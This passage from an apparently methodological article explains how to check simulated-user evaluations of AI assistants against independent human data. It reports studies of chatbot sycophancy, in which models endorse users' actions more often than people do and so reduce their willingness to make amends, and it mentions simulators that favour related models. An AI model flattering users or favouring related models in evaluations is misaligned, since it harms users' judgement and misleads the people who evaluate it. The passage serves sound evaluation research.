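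It is therefore unsafe to call a simulated estimate either an "upper bound" or a "conservative estimate". For example, a company might use Mistral Small to test how often people rely on confident answers, find a rate of 43%, and call it an upper bound because simulated users are known to be obliging, even though the human figure was 87%.

If a team has compared its simulator with people several times, on similar assistants and with the same population and outcome, and the simulator erred in the same direction every time, the team has some grounds to expect that direction again. It could also use the human data from those comparisons to estimate the size of the error and correct for it, which is more useful than a bound.

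### A measurement of a fixed test

A simulated rate can still be useful as a measure of how an assistant behaves with a particular simulator, under particular instructions, as scored by a particular judge. If the rate doubles after an update to the assistant and everything else has stayed the same, the assistant's behavior has probably changed, and the team should read the conversations to find out how. If an assistant tells a simulated patient to stop taking their medicine, that shows it can give such advice, even though the patient wasn't real.

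Keeping everything else the same takes some care, since the company that supplies the simulator may update it without much notice. Small technical details such as batch size can also change the results. When Wang and Hu ran identical prompts in batches of different sizes, one model's probability of relying on the AI moved by as much as 21.5 points on a single prompt, but its average over the questions in a subject never moved by more than two points. A team should therefore compare averages over many conversations and ignore changes in any single one.

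The 34.4% rate in *EmoAgent* came entirely from simulated patients, so the team should not multiply it by its number of users. The rate does not imply that a chatbot with a million depressed users would make 344,000 of them worse.

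## Which human checks each use needs, and what makes a check independent

A company needs data from people to find out how many users its assistant harms, to correct its simulator, or to check whether the simulator treats two assistants alike. Those data help only if their errors don't come from the simulator, the evaluated system or a related model. Human data can fail this test if participants have a chatbot answer for them, a model scores what they did, the simulator learned from the same data, or the simulator chose the cases people saw.

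### Participants who use chatbots

Many studies recruit through crowdsourcing platforms, which pay people to complete tasks online, and some of those people let a chatbot do the work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

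Nobody knows how many of these people used a model, and 8% is only four people, so the true rate on Prolific could easily be between 2% and 19%. The flagged answers do look like a model's. When asked who they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged across four versions of the survey named a scientist (six chose Alan Turing), compared with one of the 153 others.

Other estimates vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study in which 45% of participants did something that suggested chatbot use. That figure is best read as an upper limit on actual use. The paper also cites a task in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a model after being asked not to. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed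 model-written answers among them.

When models write some of the "human" answers, calibration underestimates the simulator's error. Suppose a share p of those answers comes from a model that behaves just like the simulator. If H is the true human rate and S is the simulated rate, the team will measure a gap of (1 − p) × (S − H). In the earlier calibration example, the true gap was 16 points. With 8% of answers from a model, the team would measure 14.7 points and correct most of the error. With 83.7%, it would measure 2.6 points and conclude that its simulator was nearly perfect.

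The damage may be smaller, because people who paste in a chatbot's written answers may still click the ratings themselves. The chatbots Xu and Malkin tried all passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, but only 67.4% of the people they flagged did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged people clicked carelessly, which would add noise but wouldn't copy the simulator's bias.

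Measures to stop participants from using AI work only partly. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none, down from four, though the drop may be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Choosing the platform carefully probably matters more than either measure. Checks for pasting may miss a browser agent that fills in the whole form. Xu and Malkin found no participants using one in 2025, and the agents they tested often identified themselves as AI.

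### Human conversations scored by a model

Findings from conversations with real people still contain a model's errors if a model interprets those conversations. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* shows how much real sessions can reveal about simulators, and where using a model as the judge limits what they reveal. It uses 351 sessions in which people worked with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games. Six simulators replayed these sessions, starting with the person's original request and then responding to a new agent.

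The study scores each simulator on whether it ranks nine agents as real users do, whether its simulated users behave like real ones as a group, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goals and manner of the person it represents. No simulator was best at all three. The one from *SimulatorArena* came closest to real users' ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67, or 30 of 36 pairs in the same order. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved most like real users as a group, but its correlation was 0.44, or 26 pairs. The difference of four pairs is small, but it doesn't support the idea that the most realistic simulator is the best one for comparing agents.

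The researchers also tested the evaluation methods by breaking a simulator in ten ways, for example by making it change its goal, approve broken work or favour one agent, and checking whether the scores fell. Three earlier methods each detected five or six of the ten faults, and all three missed the favouritism. The new method detected all ten, but its designers also chose the faults, and a fault counted as detected if any one of several measures fell reliably. When half of the simulated users in a batch approved broken work, the measures of group behaviour could not distinguish that batch from an intact one.

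Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the user profiles from the original sessions and also labelled the reactions. Its labelling errors can make the real and simulated rankings look alike. The simulator with the highest overall score comes from the same developer, so for that simulator, one developer's models wrote the profiles, played the user and labelled the reactions.

The reaction labels also depend only on the conversation. In one pair of replays, the user wanted a logo and a banner. One agent made the image files, while the other only gave the user prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", and a judge reading the chat would record the user as satisfied with both.

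People could fix much of this by labelling a random sample of real and simulated reactions without knowing which is which. With 400 labels of each, they could estimate an error rate of around 10% to within about three percentage points, and see whether Claude misreads real users more often than simulated ones. They would also have to open the files to catch the missing logo.

### Human data the simulator has already used

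A simulator may match human answers because they were in its training data, as with the published experiments discussed earlier. Researchers rarely check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one compared models' and people's predictions on novel scenarios.

A team that chooses a simulator's prompt by how well it matches one group of people needs data from a second group to measure its accuracy. Hullman and colleagues describe a solution by Manning and Horton, who define a complete set of scenarios, draw a random sample, and use one part of the sample to choose the prompts and another to measure their accuracy. The measured accuracy applies to the whole set, within sampling error, even if the model has memorised some scenarios, because the sample should contain about the same share of memorised scenarios as the set. It doesn't apply to anything outside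 the set, such as an assistant released next month.

Past sessions can also leak into a simulator through the user's profile. In one session from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, the original agent proposed two speech models, and the profile then listed them as the user's requirements. A simulated user with that profile might be displeased with a new agent that chose better models, even though the real person never asked for those two.

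### Cases the simulator chose

If people test only the cases that a simulator flagged, the conclusion can be wrong even if every human result is correct. In the earlier example of 200 behaviours, people would confirm that 14 of the 50 flagged ones were harmful. The team would be wrong to report that 28% of the assistant's behaviours harm users, since the true figure was 10%.

The same problem arises if a model writes the scenarios. People may react naturally to situations that real users seldom face, while the situations that trouble those users most never appear. An independent sample would be drawn at random from real conversations, with users' consent.

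### Why another model family is not enough

Because averaging several simulators leaves their shared error in place, adding more of them helps only up to a point. If s is the shared fraction of the error variance and k is the number of simulators, the remaining variance is

s + (1 − s)/k

as a fraction of a single simulator's. In Zerhoudi's opinion surveys, s was 58%. Six simulators would therefore leave 65% of the variance, and an unlimited number would leave 58%. Since the typical error goes with the square root of the variance, even an unlimited number of simulators would reduce it by only about a quarter.

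Extra simulators are still worth running because they can remove errors that the simulators don't share, and their disagreements help a team decide which cases people should check first. But a tenth simulator may agree with the other nine only because all ten learned the same thing.

### A check for each use

The right check depends on what could be wrong with the claim.

| Use | Main threat to validity | Human check | What it leaves open |
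|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | The simulator's error differs between them | Human trials of at least two systems, one related to the simulator and one unrelated | Systems that influence people in a new way |
| Screening | The simulator passes harmful cases | Human tests of a random sample of rejected cases, besides the flagged ones | Harmful cases outside the sample |
| Pilot study | Simulated users cope with things that confuse or tire people | A few people complete the whole procedure and describe where they get stuck | The size of the effect |
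| Generating hypotheses | The simulator suggests too narrow a range | Interviews, complaints and conversations from real users | Harms that users don't notice or report |
| Absolute estimate | The error has an unknown size and direction | A random sample of the system's users, with outcomes that people report or score | Rare harms, slow harms and other populations |
| Confirmatory claim | The result depends on flexible choices or familiar cases | A preregistered human test on new cases | Later versions and other settings |

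For comparisons, a human trial of one system isn't enough, because it can't show how much of the simulator's error would cancel. With trials of two systems, A and B, the team can calculate

[S(A) − S(B)] − [H(A) − H(B)]

which, apart from noise, is the part of the error that doesn't cancel. If A comes from the simulator's developer and B does not, favouritism towards related models will appear here. The three evaluation methods that missed the planted favouritism also show why a team can't rely on realistic-looking conversations to rule it out.

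With 400 people per system and human rates of 20% and 30%, the standard error of the difference between the rates is about three points. The team would have about an 80% chance of detecting an 8.5-point difference in the simulator's error, but would usually miss a three-point difference. Adding another related system and another unrelated one would help separate favouritism from other differences between A and B.

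Screening also needs human tests of behaviours the simulator didn't flag, even though flagged ones are likelier to be harmful. If people test 30 of the 150 unflagged behaviours from the earlier example and find none harmful, as many as 12 of the 150 could still be harmful at 95% confidence. The team also has to draw the 30 at random, because testing those that came closest to being flagged would reveal little about the harms the simulator misses entirely.

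For a confirmatory claim, the team should fix the hypothesis, the outcome, the sample size and the rule for excluding suspected chatbot users before it collects the human data. If it leaves the exclusion rule open, it could later drop either everyone who pasted text or only those who admitted using AI, depending on which gives the better result. If the team will use a simulator to make the estimate more precise, it should also fix the simulator's model and prompt in advance. The cases should be new to both the team and the simulator, because researchers who have seen the old results may write a hypothesis that fits them.

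### A sycophancy study that divides the work

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when people ask chatbots about their personal lives. They measured the chatbots' behaviour automatically and its effects on human participants, so the study needed no simulated people.

To measure behaviour, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from seven developers questions and statements that people had posted online, and recorded how often each model endorsed what the person had done. One dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The researchers told each model to answer only with one of the forum's two verdicts, so they needed no judge to interpret the answer.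 On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

That figure doesn't clearly show a bias towards agreement, because every post had the same verdict, so a model that answered at random would also have sided with half of the posters. The advice questions are better evidence because the researchers compared the models with human advisers, who endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. Across the whole study, the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

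GPT-4o, which was also one of the 11 models, labeled whether each reply endorsed the action for the advice questions and a third dataset of statements about harmful actions. Human annotators found its labels reliable when a reply clearly endorsed or rejected the action, but not when the endorsement was implicit, so the main results leave out the unclear replies. For a typical model, this left 885 of 3,027 advice questions. Other ways of handling the unclear replies gave the same overall pattern.

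To measure the effects on people, the researchers ran two preregistered experiments on Prolific. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight rounds, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the supportive version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, added an experiment with 801 people. Whether participants were told that the reply came from a person or from an AI did not significantly change either effect.

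The claim that chatbots endorse people's actions more often than other people do depends on the automated part, which relies partly on GPT-4o's labels. The claim that endorsement makes people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends depends entirely on the experiments, so it would be unaffected even if GPT-4o had mislabelled every advice reply. The broader claim that today's chatbots harm users' judgement needs both parts and a link between them, which Cheng and colleagues supplied by checking that their supportive chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

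The study also mostly avoids the four failures of independence. Participants rated themselves, so the result didn't depend on a judge. Any who used chatbots to answer would have been split randomly between the groups, and if their ratings ignored the reply they received, they would have made the effect look smaller. The Reddit posts may have been in the models' training data, but a model that had memorized the verdicts would have sided with fewer posters. A model did influence the choice of the four imagined conflicts, because they were ones where GPT-4o had disagreed with the community. They are useful for showing that an effect exists, but not for estimating its average size. The live experiment is better in this respect because participants used their own conflicts, although these had to resemble one of four types.

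Simulating users with several model families would probably not have removed the need for the human experiments. Excessive endorsement was widespread among the models in the automated test, which came from all seven developers. A simulated user built on one of these models might therefore fail to flag an assistant that takes the user's side.

Asking people only about their satisfaction would not have exposed the problem either, even though their answers would have been independent of the models. In both of the original experiments, participants rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again, so this check would have favoured the more harmful assistant.

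### The limits of testing on people

Cost is less of an obstacle to a single experiment than people often suppose. Cheng and colleagues paid each participant $2.50 for the 12-minute study and $4 for the 20-minute one, or about $5,200 in total for the final samples. But costs grow with the number of questions. A company that tested ten possible harms in three countries every month, at $3,200 per trial, would spend about $1.15 million a year on participants alone. A large developer could afford that, but most university groups could not, so a simulator that narrows the list of harms to test remains useful.

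Detecting rare harms requires much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant doubles the rate of a serious harm from one person in 1,000 to one in 500, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups. The total of about 47,000 is more than four times the 10,101 people in the largest manipulation study. Researchers can also go wrong by treating results from small human samples as the truth. Hullman and colleagues found that few studies validating simulators accounted for noise and bias in the human results they used as a benchmark.

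Ethics limits which harms researchers can test. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts and debriefed participants afterwards. Their automated tests showed that chatbots also endorse much more harmful actions, so the researchers suspect the real effects could be far more severe. They could not responsibly test this by causing those effects. Researchers can instead study people who have already used a chatbot during a crisis, or ask clinicians to assess what it said. Neither method assigns people to chatbots at random, and people who are already getting worse may turn to a chatbot more often, which would make the chatbot look harmful even if it had no effect.

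Slow harms are also hard to check. Participants in the live experiment reported their intentions right after one conversation, which doesn't show whether they apologised the following week or stopped confiding in friends after a year of supportive replies. Using the immediate ratings to infer this later behaviour requires the same surrogacy assumption as calibration, but with a short-term human outcome in place of a simulated one.

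A six-month trial would answer the question more directly, but the company may have replaced the assistant before the trial ends. The company could instead release a change to most users, keep a randomly chosen group on the old version, and compare the groups months later. That comparison would come too late to inform the decision about this release, but it could guide the next one.
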